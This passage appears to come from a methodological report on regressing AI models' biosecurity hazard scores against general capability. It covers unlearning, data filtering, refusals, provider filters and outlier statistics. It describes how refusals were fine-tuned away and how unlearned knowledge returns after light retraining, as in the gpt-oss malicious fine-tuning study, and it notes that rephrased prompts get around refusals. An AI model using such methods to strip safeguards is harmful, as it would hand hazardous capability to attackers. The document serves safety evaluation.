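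Another clue is how well a model performs when the prompt includes the relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts from a supplied abstract almost as well as the unfiltered model. A model whose developer had disrupted its processing of hazardous text would probably still fail.

Counting how often a model gives no valid answer can also help identify suppressed models. Such failures put the unlearned Zephyr well below chance under Doshi and Stickland's scoring rule. If a model fails this way on hazardous questions but not on ordinary ones, lack of knowledge is not the whole explanation, because a model that only lacked the facts could still guess.

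The most sensitive check is to compare a model directly with its parent or unfiltered twin, using the same questions and scoring rule. The two models share most of their peculiarities, which cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering lowered the score by 2.9 points, a clear drop given that each score had a margin of 0.4. A residual of −2.9 would not stand out in a regression where ordinary models scatter by several points.

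For unlearned models, the parent model is usually public. Filtered models rarely have a public counterpart trained on unfiltered data, because the developer would have to pay for a second pretraining run. Comparing two configurations of the same model helps to detect safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as such a pair. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable scores far below Mythos on a hazard test, the safeguards are responsible rather than a loss of knowledge.

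### Refusals that look like missing knowledge

A refusal gets no credit on most tests, so refusals can produce the same low score as suppression. For its 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with viruses of particular concern, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, yet both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. With refusals counted as errors, Opus 4 could not have scored above 10%, and it would have looked like a thoroughly suppressed model on a plot.

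Dropping the refusals can inflate a model's score, because a model is more likely to answer the questions that seem harmless, and these may also be easier. Opus 4's higher score is based on less than a tenth of the test, so it does not establish that Opus 4 knows more than GPT-5.5.

Suppose a test has 200 questions. A model refuses 80 and gets 90 of the other 120 right, and the regression line predicts 70% for a model of its capability.

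| Treatment of the 80 refusals | Calculation | Hazard score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 90 / 200 | 45% | −25 |
| Credit at chance (four choices) | (90 + 20) / 200 | 55% | −15 |
| Drop | 90 / 120 | 75% | +5 |
| Assume all correct | (90 + 80) / 200 | 85% | +15 |

Without more information, the model's residual could lie anywhere from −25 to +15, the limits given by the first and last rows. Scoring every other model on the same 120 questions and refitting the line gives a fairer comparison. If the new line predicts 80% on those questions, then the model's 75% is slightly below the prediction, and its apparent 5-point advantage came from easier questions.

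Some answers contain a refusal but still show knowledge. In one set of DNA-fragment design tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In another task, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. Dropping every run with a refusal loses these partial successes, so it helps to report the score with and without those runs, as SecureBio does.

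#### Who refuses, the model or the provider

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's safety filter. They wrote 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published work, and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard in an attached file, such as a toxin's sequence. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards.

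Provider filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. The 4% understates how often the model refuses, because the model received only the 60% of tasks that passed the filter. It refused about one in fifteen of those.

Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed hazards, and the two refusal rates were closely correlated across combinations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" and do not detect the biological danger itself. A hazard test full of technical terms could therefore trigger a filter even when its questions are harmless.

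Wintermute and colleagues' method for detecting refusals is easy to copy. Filters leave recognisable traces in the record of a run, such as a fixed error message from OpenAI or xAI, or a stop code from Anthropic. Refusals by the model vary in wording, so the team had another model read each record and label the refusals. They calculated the refusal rate over all attempts, but left out refused and failed runs when they calculated how often a model made the right decision. An analyst who copies figures from several papers therefore has to check the denominator of each.

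Refusal rates also vary widely between companies. In Wintermute and colleagues' results, Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both sets of tasks. If an analyst counts refusals as errors, several models from one company can therefore fall below the regression line together. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models in a more controlled way, using groups of three matched prompts that differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class, so incidental differences in wording can't explain a refusal.

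Refusal rates also change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models, reports that over about three months Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% because Google added a filter, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict. The same model can get different hazard scores just because it was tested on different dates, so an analyst should record the test date with each score.

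#### Safeguards without a visible refusal

Sometimes a different model answers in place of the one under test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that a broad range of biology questions to Fable 5 went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable's point on the plot would then combine its own capability index with another model's hazard score. A hazard score close to the weaker model's suggests a switch, and a notice of the switch in the output is stronger evidence.

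Providers can also weaken answers silently. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with building highly capable AI without notifying users, through methods such as changing the prompt or steering the model's activations. Anthropic has since modified this policy. The restriction did not concern biology, but it shows that a model that doesn't refuse any questions may still give weakened answers.

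#### Reading the answer from probabilities

On multiple-choice tests, an analyst can avoid most refusals by taking the model's most probable answer letter, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP, instead of having it write a response. This method compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so it yields an answer even when the model would most likely have begun with "I can't help".

The method needs access to the probabilities. Anyone running an open model has them, but many closed models return only finished text, and a provider's filter may block the question before the model processes it. For those models, an analyst has to count refusals instead. Varying the wording of the question can also help. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tests refusals with direct, educational, role-play and disguised versions of requests. If a model answers one version correctly and refuses another, it has the knowledge.

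A score near chance does not rule out refusal training as the cause, even when the score is based on answer probabilities. Łucki and colleagues trained a version of Zephyr-7B only to refuse hazardous questions, and it scored close to chance in biology even though they took its most probable letter as its answer. Their training deliberately targeted such questions, so ordinary safety training may have much less effect.

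### Studentised residuals, leverage and Cook's distance

A raw residual is hard to judge without knowing how much ordinary models scatter around the regression line and how far the model itself has moved it. Three standard statistics account for these effects. Let *n* be the number of models, *x*ᵢ the capability index of model *i*, *x̄* the average index, and *e*ᵢ the residual.

Leverage measures how strongly a model can pull the line towards itself:

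*h*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²

A model's leverage, *h*ᵢ, depends only on the capability index. Models at either end of the index's range have the most leverage, and the average leverage is 2/*n*. A model's residual, *e*ᵢ, equals (1 − *h*ᵢ) times the residual it would have if the analyst fitted the line without it, so high leverage shrinks the residual.

The studentised residual corrects for this and divides by the normal scatter:

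*t*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / (*s*₍ᵢ₎ · √(1 − *h*ᵢ))

Here *s*₍ᵢ₎ is the residual standard deviation in a fit that leaves out model *i*, with *n* − 3 in the denominator. Including the model would let a large outlier inflate the scatter used to judge it. If the model is ordinary and the usual regression assumptions hold, *t*ᵢ follows a t-distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom.

In a large sample, about one ordinary model in twenty will fall outside ±2, so an analyst who checks every model needs a stricter limit. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of models gives a cutoff of about ±4.0 for ten models. The assumptions hold only approximately here, because hazard scores bunch near the chance floor and 100%.

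Cook's distance combines residual and leverage to measure how much the whole line moves when the analyst leaves out one model:

*D*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ² / (2*s*²)) · *h*ᵢ / (1 − *h*ᵢ)²

In this formula, *s*² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by *n* − 2. Common warning levels for Cook's distance are 4/*n* and, more strictly, 1. A suppressed model of average capability can have a very large studentised residual but a modest Cook's distance, because it lowers the fitted line without changing its slope much.

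#### How suppressed models hide one another

All three statistics leave out one model at a time, so they can fail when a sample contains several suppressed models, a problem statisticians call masking. When one suppressed model is left out, the others remain in the fit, pull the line down and widen the scatter.

An invented sample of ten models shows the effect. Their capability indices run from 1 to 10, and without suppression their hazard scores would be 41, 41, 49, 49, 57, 57, 65, 65, 73 and 73. In the first case, suppression lowers only model 9's score, to 30. In the second, it lowers the scores of models 8, 9 and 10 to 30. The table shows the four most capable models.

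| Model | One suppressed: *t* | Cook's distance | Three suppressed: *t* | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | **−1.0** | 0.11 |
| 9 | **−16.4** | 1.29 | **−0.9** | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.32 | **−0.8** | 0.20 |

The suppressed models are in bold. When only one model is suppressed, it is easy to spot. When three are suppressed, none of them looks unusual, and no model's Cook's distance reaches the cutoff of 4/*n*, which is 0.4 here. The fitted line then slopes downwards, and the most suspicious point is model 7, an unaltered model.

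The remedy is to exclude all the models with a known or suspected history of suppression together, fit the line to the rest, and measure how far each excluded model falls from it. In this example, a line through models 1 to 7 has a slope of 4, and the three suppressed models lie 37, 41 and 45 points below it. Each is about 12 standard errors from its predicted score, after allowing for the uncertainty of extending the line beyond model 7. Checking provenance comes first because the statistics work much better once an analyst has a good idea of which models to leave out.

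Setting models aside to look for outliers doesn't settle whether they belong in the final regression, which depends on what it should estimate.

### Causes of a low residual

A low residual is a reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that anyone suppressed it. Several causes can act together, such as when a company filters its training data and then adds refusals.

| Cause | Typical sign |
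|---|---|
| Unlearning | Normal in subjects left alone, low in harmless neighbours such as virology; the parent model scores normally; the score often returns after retraining on unrelated text |
| Data filtering | Near chance with answer choices hidden, but good answers when the prompt supplies the facts; little change after retraining on unrelated text |
| Refusal by the model | Written refusals; a higher score when the analyst drops them or reads the answer from probabilities |
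| Provider's filter | A fixed error message or stop code; results that change with the test date or the access route |
| Switch to a weaker model | A hazard score close to the weaker model's; sometimes a notice in the output |
| Silent weakening of answers | No refusals, but a higher score from a less restricted configuration of the same model |
| Overstated capability index | Negative residuals in harmless subjects too |
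| Specialisation in another field, such as maths | Low scores across biology and chemistry, including their harmless parts |
| Different scoring rule or question set | The gap disappears when all models take the same test under the same rule |
| Straight line through a curved relationship | Several models of similar capability fall below the line together |
| Chance | A small residual that changes sign between halves of the test |

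## Deciding what the regression should estimate

An analyst who has identified the suppressed models in a sample can keep them, leave them out, replace their scores or study them as a separate group. Each choice suits a different question, so none is right in general.

| Question | Hazard score to enter | What to do with suppressed models |
|---|---|---|
| What do models show as served? | Measured score | Keep them |
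| What would a model of this capability know if nobody had intervened? | Measured score of unmodified models | Leave them out, or use the score of the parent or unfiltered twin |
| What could someone holding the weights obtain for a given budget? | Score after the same retraining for every model | Keep them |
| Can hazard be separated from capability? | Measured score | Compare them with a line fitted to the unmodified models |

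Two models show how much the choice matters. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology part from 63.7% to 31.2%, but its MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The weakly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* scores 41.2% on WMDP's biology part, compared with 52.8% for its unfiltered twin, although their MMLU scores are almost the same, at 44.8% and 44.9%.

The line fitted to Li and colleagues' three unmodified models predicts a biology score of 63.4% for the unlearned Zephyr and 53.0% for the filtered model. The filtered model's MMLU score is far below those of the three models, but its unfiltered twin scores within half a point of the line, which is some evidence that the line still predicts well at lower MMLU scores.

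### What models show as served

A regulator who wants to know what the public can get from today's models should enter each model's measured score and keep the suppressed models in the fit. By this standard, the unlearned Zephyr is ten points less hazardous than the filtered model, even though it is more capable.

The hazard score should reflect everything that comes with the model, including refusals and search tools, and a knowledge test can miss the effects of both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* tested four models on WMDP's chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. If accuracy were used as the hazard score, the two models would score about the same, although a user could get far more dangerous help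 from GPT-4o. Search tools, by contrast, can raise the hazard, particularly for a filtered model, which can use the facts it finds.

For open models, a score of this kind holds only until someone changes the model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure describes Beam as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

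### What a model would know without intervention

A developer may want to predict how hazardous a planned model will be. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a common shortcut called a relative capability assessment. The developer compares a new model with older ones, preferably on tests that correlate strongly with broad capability, and infers how capable the new model is likely to be in high-risk fields.

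Including suppressed models in the regression distorts such a forecast. The line through Li and colleagues' three unmodified models predicts a biology score of 74% for an ordinary model with an MMLU score of 70%. Adding the three unlearned versions leaves the slope almost unchanged, at 0.84, but lowers the line by 19 points, so the prediction falls to 55%. An ordinary model that scored 74% would then look unusually dangerous.

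The analyst should therefore leave the unlearned Zephyr out. Its parent's score could replace it only if the parent were not already in the sample, because otherwise the parent would count twice. The analyst can replace the filtered model with its twin, which scores 52.8%. Most filtered models have no twin, so the analyst has to leave them out.

### What someone holding the weights could obtain

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, so its score at release is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with it. The relevant score is the one it reaches after retraining, which depends on how much the attacker spends and what text they have. OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt to measure that score before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

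#### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI had already tried to limit what the model knew by reusing GPT-4o's CBRN filters and cutting several biology-related datasets to about half their size. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

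Their method, malicious fine-tuning, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering its general scores. To raise its skill in biology, they trained it to browse the web while reasoning and gave it biology tasks, including WMDP's own biology and chemistry questions. They also had o3 plant errors in published laboratory protocols for the model to find, because early experiments had shown that the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors. For cybersecurity they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string.

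The fine-tuned model was trained on WMDP, so other tests were needed to measure the result. The table compares the model with o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (know-how that is hard to find in print) | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
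| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on the stages of an attack) | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests, run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Two of the questions can have very different answers for a single model, as gpt-oss's results on the Gryphon test show. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. An analyst would use the zero to study models as served and the higher score to study what an attacker could obtain.

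Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding browsing, but the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

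OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. The study contributed to the decision to release the weights.

#### What the study left out

Wallace and colleagues never trained the model on the documents that the CBRN filters had removed, and they say doing so might have raised its scores further. This omission matters because those documents are the most direct source of the facts a filtered model lacks. Browsing could have supplied some of those facts, but not necessarily in a form the model could use well. Training on the documents would have been cheap for an attacker with millions of dollars, judging by the price of retraining the *Deep Ignorance* models.

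Wallace and colleagues checked whether the reduction in biology data had affected gpt-oss's performance in biology. They compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs about as well on general science and maths tests but whose developers had not reduced its biology data in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training and expected it to do better in biology than gpt-oss, but the two models scored about the same. In regression terms, gpt-oss had an ordinary residual even though it was documented as a suppressed model.

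Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is plausible for ordinary biology, but the comparison depends on the halved datasets, and the paper does not show that o4-mini's training data had not gone through the CBRN filters. If both models' data went through those filters, the comparison provides no evidence about the text they removed.

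#### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted nine of those, while METR counts eight.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days on how to draw out or test catastrophic capabilities. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its text.

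METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent and considers five of them done. For instance, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated scores, and it added the training data on faulty protocols. It also reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, which helps distinguish unwillingness from inability.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see how OpenAI retrained the model but not what score would have counted as too dangerous.

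METR also points out that the result applies only to the kind of attacker the study assumed. For example, the study did not cover a biology company that retrains the model far more heavily for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights, which others could then build on. Reports of scores after retraining should always state the retraining budget and training text, and preferably give scores at several budgets.

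#### Why every model needs the same retraining

On its own biology tests, OpenAI gave fine-tuning and browsing only to its own model, gpt-oss. It ran DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without either, using prompts designed to get around refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could get from those three models. For a release decision, this error is cautious because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. In a regression, it would raise only gpt-oss's hazard score, and the model could reach or pass the regression line just because of the extra training.

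This distortion can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers suspected that the newer models had practised tasks of this kind more, so they gave every model the same practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

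Next, the researchers created such a gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers then trained both groups, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

An analyst who retrains only the suspected model repeats the middle step of that experiment. Retraining would have raised any model's score somewhat, as it did for Rosati and colleagues' unmodified Llama. The suspected model's new score would therefore reflect both recovered knowledge and ordinary practice, and the analyst could not separate the two by comparing it with the unretrained models on the line.

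Giving every model the same training may also reduce the scatter around the regression line. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models identical training for each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked the models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and a single factor then explained 86% of the variation in scores. If hazard tests behave the same way, ordinary models would lie closer to the line after equal retraining, and a model that still lacked the knowledge would be easier to spot. But none of the 24 benchmarks was a hazard test, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

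The result still depends on the training text. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. In their alternative, the model learns the answer format from a single labelled example, then practises on the test questions themselves, treating its most frequent answer to each as correct. Scores varied by less than 1% with this method.

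This kind of practice lets evaluators run a hazard test without collecting dangerous text. But it can only bring out knowledge that a model already has, so it cannot show what an attacker could teach a filtered model. Wang and Heckel also warn that it can fail when a model starts with too little competence, which may well be true of a suppressed model that scores near chance.

#### Retraining the two example models

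Łucki and colleagues found that training the unlearned Zephyr on ten harmless examples brings its score back to 61.6%. Training the filtered model on harmless text did not change its score, and training it on multiple-choice questions did not narrow the gap to its unfiltered twin. An attacker would need the hazardous papers to raise the filtered model's score by much.

Retraining can also move a model along the capability axis. O'Brien and colleagues found that MMLU fell by 2.1 points for the twin and 3.2 points for the filtered model after the multiple-choice practice. It makes more sense to plot the retrained hazard score against the capability index from before retraining. That index is available when a model is released, and a model does not become less dangerous because narrow training has made it worse at unrelated subjects such as history.

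### Whether hazard can be separated from capability

Even a strong correlation between hazard and capability among unmodified models cannot show whether developers can lower one without the other, because nobody tried to separate the two in those models. Suppressed models can test this because their developers tried to lower hazard while preserving capability. The analyst fits the line to the unmodified models, treats the suppressed models as the treated group, and uses their residuals from that line to estimate the effect of suppression.

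The unlearned Zephyr lies 32 points below the line, and unlearning lowered its MMLU score by 1.0 point. The filtered model lies 12 points below the line, and filtering lowered its MMLU score by 0.1. The raw residuals exaggerate the difference between the two methods because the filtered model started closer to chance. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-chance score, while the filtered model's above-chance score was 42% lower than its unfiltered twin's. On this test, both methods removed a good part of the hazard score with little loss of general capability.

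The treated group has to include failed attempts at suppression. SSD damaged Zephyr's general capability along with its hazardous knowledge, which left the model almost exactly on the regression line, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general capability would suggest. Dropping such models would make suppression look more reliable than it is. Published methods are probably already skewed toward successes, since researchers are less likely to write up a method that did nothing.

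An analyst can also ask whether the separation survives retraining. The table shows whether it does for each of the two models, given a retraining budget of harmless text.

| Question | Zephyr-7B after RMU | Weakly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Score as served | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Score without intervention | 63.7% (parent) | 52.8% (twin) |
| Score after retraining on harmless text | 61.6% | About 41% |
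| Distance below the line as served | 32 points | 12 points |
| Distance below the same line after retraining | 2 points | About 12 points |

Zephyr looks ten points safer as served, but for someone who can retrain it on a few harmless examples, it is the more hazardous model by about twenty points. The last row is only approximate because nobody has done the same retraining on the models used to fit the line.

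Zephyr and the filtered model also differ in design and general ability, but *Deep Ignorance* contains a closer comparison. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the same unfiltered twin. With the answer choices visible, the circuit-broken models scored somewhat lower than the filtered ones. Training on Wikipedia articles then undid the circuit breaking but not the filtering, and the circuit-broken models scored higher. So which of the two is the better outlier depends on the question, even when both come from the same design and data.

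### The dispute over exclusion

Leaving models out of a regression always invites suspicion, and here there are good arguments on both sides.

The case for excluding these models is that a deliberately lowered score carries no information about how hazard normally rises with capability. A researcher studying how blood pressure rises with age would not analyze patients on blood-pressure drugs as if they were untreated. The unlearned Zephyr's score of 31.2% reflects how strongly Li and colleagues applied RMU, and they could have stopped at 50%.

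The medical comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Doctors give the drugs to people whose blood pressure is high, so a study without those patients underestimates the natural rise. Developers may likewise filter the training data of the models that worry them most. Excluding those models could leave the regression with few points at high capability, where people most want a forecast.

A more serious objection is that an analyst can make the line fit more tightly by dropping low points. Suppose eight invented models, none of them suppressed, have capability indices from 1 to 8 and hazard scores of 47, 45, 55, 47, 63, 61, 71 and 75. A line through all eight explains 85% of the variance, and a typical model lies about 4.8 points from it. If the analyst decides that models 4 and 6 look suppressed and removes them, the new line explains 97% of the remaining variance, and the typical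 distance falls to 2.5 points. Model 4 now lies 11 points below the line, more than four times the typical distance. This seems to confirm that removing it was right, but the reasoning is circular, because the gap looks so large partly as a result of the removal.

Critics of exclusion can also argue that suppression is now part of how developers make models. If most new models go through some filter, a regression line fitted without them describes a kind of model that hardly anyone releases. This objection is decisive if the regression is meant to describe models as served. It is weaker if the regression is meant to estimate what models would know without intervention, which is the estimate needed to measure what the filters achieve.

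"Without intervention" is hard to define, because every developer's training choices affect what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues added scientific text to the last phase of training partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data by testing its effect on benchmarks. In practice, the regression line can only describe what models know when their developers make the usual choices and do not try to reduce hazardous knowledge.

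#### Excluding by documented treatment

Analysts can best answer the charge that they manufactured a line by choosing which models to exclude without looking at the residuals. They exclude a model only if a document shows that someone unlearned its hazardous knowledge or filtered such knowledge from its training data, and they list the exclusions before fitting anything. In the invented sample, this rule keeps models 4 and 6, so the genuine scatter around the line remains.

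The rule also excludes models whose scores look normal. It excludes gpt-oss because OpenAI documents CBRN filtering for it, even though its biology scores are on trend. It also excludes GPT-4o, although its 70–75% on the chemistry questions was level with o1 and well above the other two models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. An analyst who kept the treated models that were on trend and dropped the ones below it would again be selecting on the residual.

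The same rule applies to models with low scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 45% of those chemistry questions correctly. That may be a reason to look for evidence of filtering, but the model stays in the regression unless such evidence is found.

#### Models with undisclosed filtering

The rule works least well when developers disclose little. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several frontier developers mention filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Developers also used SecureBio's topic lists for several frontier models that nobody has named. Some suppressed models will therefore remain in a sample meant to exclude them.

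A rule that excludes models with disclosed suppression is also unfair to the developers who disclose it. If two companies use the same filter and only one discloses it, the rule excludes that company's model and keeps the other's. The fitted line then describes models whose developers have disclosed no suppression, and the analyst should label it that way.

If a share *p* of the remaining models went through a filter that lowers scores by *d* points on average, the regression line is about *p* · *d* points too low. If a third of them did, the error would be about 1 point using the 2.9-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured at Anthropic, or about 4 points using the 11.6 points by which the weak filter lowered the twin's score. The slope could be wrong too, since filtering seems to reduce the scores of larger models more.

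An analyst can check how much undisclosed filtering matters by refitting the line without the models whose history is unknown. Few models will remain, mostly open ones with published training data, and most of them will be small. If the two lines agree over the capability range they share, undisclosed filtering probably has little effect on the fit there. If they differ, the results should include both lines.

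Hidden suppression lowers the reference line, so the documented suppressed models appear closer to it than they should. Forecasts of what an unmodified model would know are therefore too low, which is dangerous because they understate the hazard. Estimates of how far suppression can separate hazard from capability are also too low, but that error is on the cautious side.

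## Fitting the line with suppressed models in the data

Suppressing hazardous biology knowledge also lowers scores on ordinary biology questions. This can reduce a model's general capability score, which moves the model left on the plot and makes its hazard score appear less far below the line than it should. An analyst should therefore correct the general capability scores before fitting the line.

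### Cleaning the capability index

The correction is to drop the affected subjects from the index for every model, suppressed or not. O'Brien and colleagues' 53-subject version of MMLU already does this for biology by leaving out virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. They also report a separate score for high-school and college biology, which shows whether a filter has damaged harmless knowledge. If a developer has also unlearned cybersecurity, the index should leave out computer security too.

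An index built from many benchmarks needs the same treatment. Ren and colleagues combined twelve, including MMLU and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For a regression of biological hazard, an analyst could drop MedQA, trim MMLU and extract the principal component again. It is safer to calculate the averages, standard deviations and weights from the unmodified models alone and then apply them to the suppressed ones, so that the suppressed models don't affect the scale.

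The analyst should choose which subjects to drop from the index based on what the developer tried to remove, before looking at any scores. Dropping the subjects whose scores fell most would make any suppression look precise. Dropping too many is also a mistake, because a model that is simply good at biology will fall above the line if the index contains no biology.

### Six models and three lines

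The example in the rest of this section uses six models from Li and colleagues: Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and the version of each after RMU. MMLU is the capability index and the biology part of WMDP is the hazard score. The last column gives each model's residual from a line through the three parent models.

| Model | MMLU | Biology hazard score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 63.7 | −0.6 |
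| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 74.8 | +1.9 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 75.3 | −1.3 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 57.1 | 31.2 | −32.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 67.1 | 34.0 | −37.9 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 70.6 | 30.7 | −44.2 |

Six models are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few for inference. Even the parents' line, which fits closely, has a 95% interval for its slope of −2.1 to 3.8.

The next table shows how much the fit depends on which models are included. Pearson's correlation, unlike Spearman's, measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

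| Models in the fit | Slope | Intercept | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parents | 0.85 | 14.8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All six | 0.84 | −3.6 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Parents and unlearned Yi-34B | −0.29 | 81.0 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

Adding a single unlearned model is enough to reverse the sign of the slope. With all three, the slope looks right but the correlation drops sharply. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low, a sign that a test measures something other than general capability. By that rule, one would conclude from the six-model sample that WMDP is largely separate from capability, even though the test and the three ordinary models have not changed.

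If the goal is to describe models as served, 0.25 is the correct correlation for this sample. But half the sample is unlearned only because the example pairs each parent with its RMU version. A different mix would give a different correlation, so the mix should match the models people actually use.

The slopes for the parent models alone (0.85) and for all six models (0.84) agree only by coincidence. The slope among the three unlearned models alone is 0.03, and fitting a single slope within both groups gives 0.47. The remaining 0.37 of the six-model slope comes from the gap between the groups. On average, the unlearned models score 39.3 points lower than their parents on the biology test and 1.4 points lower on MMLU. This puts them below and slightly to the left of their parents, which makes the line through all six models steeper.

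Dropping virology and computer security from the index removes much of that tilt. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, the average gap on MMLU shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.5. The slope through all six models then falls from 0.84 to 0.58, while the parents' slope stays at 0.85. The unlearned models' residuals from the parents' line grow by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The calculations below use ordinary MMLU scores because those are the published ones.

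### Leaving the suppressed models out

The simplest way to estimate what models know without intervention is to fit the line to the unmodified models only. The same result comes from keeping every model and giving each suppressed one its own indicator, a variable that equals 1 for that model and 0 for all others:

*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* · *x*ᵢ + Σₖ *γ*ₖ · 1[*i* = *k*] + *ε*ᵢ

Here *y* is the hazard score, *x* is the capability index, *k* runs over the suppressed models and *ε* is the error. Each *γ* affects only one model, so the fit can always match that model's score exactly. The model then has no influence on *a* or *b*, and its *γ* equals its residual from the line fitted to the other models. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) points out that testing whether a *γ* is zero is the same as testing the model's studentised residual.

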